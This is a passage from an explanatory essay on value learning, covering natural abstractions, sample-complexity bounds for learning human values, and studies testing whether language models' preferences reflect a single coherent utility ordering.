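A defender of utility functions could accept much of this and still use them as approximations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, and they want any replacement to be similarly compact. Negotiated standards also have a measurement problem, because somebody still has to infer which standards people would accept from what they say and do. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often the weighing step produces a stable ranking, which experiments could answer for one kind of decision at a time.

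### Shared concepts and private weights

A machine also needs to know what people's preferences are about. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that people care about high-level objects rather than quantum fields, and that the inputs to someone's values are variables in her own model of the world. He has little faith in asking people what they want, since someone may say her favourite food is kale salad just to make a good impression. He puts more hope in the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many kinds of mind arrive at the same concepts. If it is true, some of the variables in Ruth's model probably correspond to things in the world that a machine would also represent.

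In an online discussion, Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85 per cent that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less certain about values themselves, mainly because they can differ widely between cultures. A machine might therefore learn what silence and neighbours are without studying Ruth, but it would have to study her to learn how much rent she would pay for silence.

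Even recovering human concepts from a machine's latent variables may be difficult. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper suggested using its first theorem to do this, but added that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine, even approximately. Suppose Ruth wants to know whether a friend truly enjoys her company. The odds are even at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Each of two sets of recordings leaves a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, or 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees only that the machine's variables leave no more than 0.94 bits.

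### Does learning need few dimensions?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of channels. The argument uses a result by Abbeel and Ng about how many demonstrations an algorithm needs when the reward depends on k features:

m ≥ 2k·ln(2k/δ) / (ε·(1 − γ))²

Here γ determines how far ahead the person plans, ε is the loss we tolerate and δ is the chance of failure we accept. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Abbeel and Ng's result implies that about 21 billion demonstrations are enough to learn a thousand features and about 120 million are enough for ten. Fewer might also be enough, so the calculation doesn't prove the post's conclusion that complex values would be hopeless to learn.

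Redundancy would be easier to achieve with fewer dimensions. If each choice matches a yes-or-no preference 80 per cent of the time, 15 choices nearly determine the preference, and a second group of 15 provides redundancy. If every choice reflected just one preference, that redundancy would take 300 choices for ten preferences and 30,000 for a thousand.

But the number of dimensions is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A supporter of the argument noted that a single direction in a language model's internal activity often controls whether it behaves badly across many unrelated topics. Another commenter replied that a model may well have a single direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction gets its meaning from the rest of the network. People's values also depend on their experiences, so simple innate rewards needn't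 produce simple values.

### Do language models have a single ordering?

Researchers have also fitted utility models to the choices of language models. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that preferences become more coherent as models grow. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utility rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ordering lies behind a model's choices. They had seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters compare jokes, possible victims of a driverless car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If the choices come from one ordering with equal noise for every option, and a model usually picks a over b and b over c, then it must pick a over c at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices.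 In nearly all cases the models violated this rule more than chance allows, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. A mixture of several orderings often predicted new comparisons better than a single one. But one model's orderings put Denver third among 50 cities in some cases and 41st in another, so several orderings can reflect confusion rather than several values. Correlated or unequal noise might also explain the violations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that 24 models stated with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found that the correlation fell to around zero or below when the models could give neutral answers in the scenarios.

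A utility model can fit well despite such violations. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) takes good fit as a sign of coherence, but checks only whether the fitted model predicts which option wins more than half the time. If Ruth chose the lane flat over the bar flat 55 per cent of the time instead of the required 92, this check would still count a success. Even a perfect fit would not show what causes the choices. A language model that knows the populations of cities will rank them perfectly by size without preferring large cities, and its answers about saving lives may likewise repeat an ordering from its training text. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers can inspect the scores from which a language model computes its choice. When there are only two answers, these scores fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so every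 choice has a "difference in reward" by construction. To show that the choices have a common cause, researchers would have to find an internal state that recurs across many different questions, change it, and see whether all the choices shift together.
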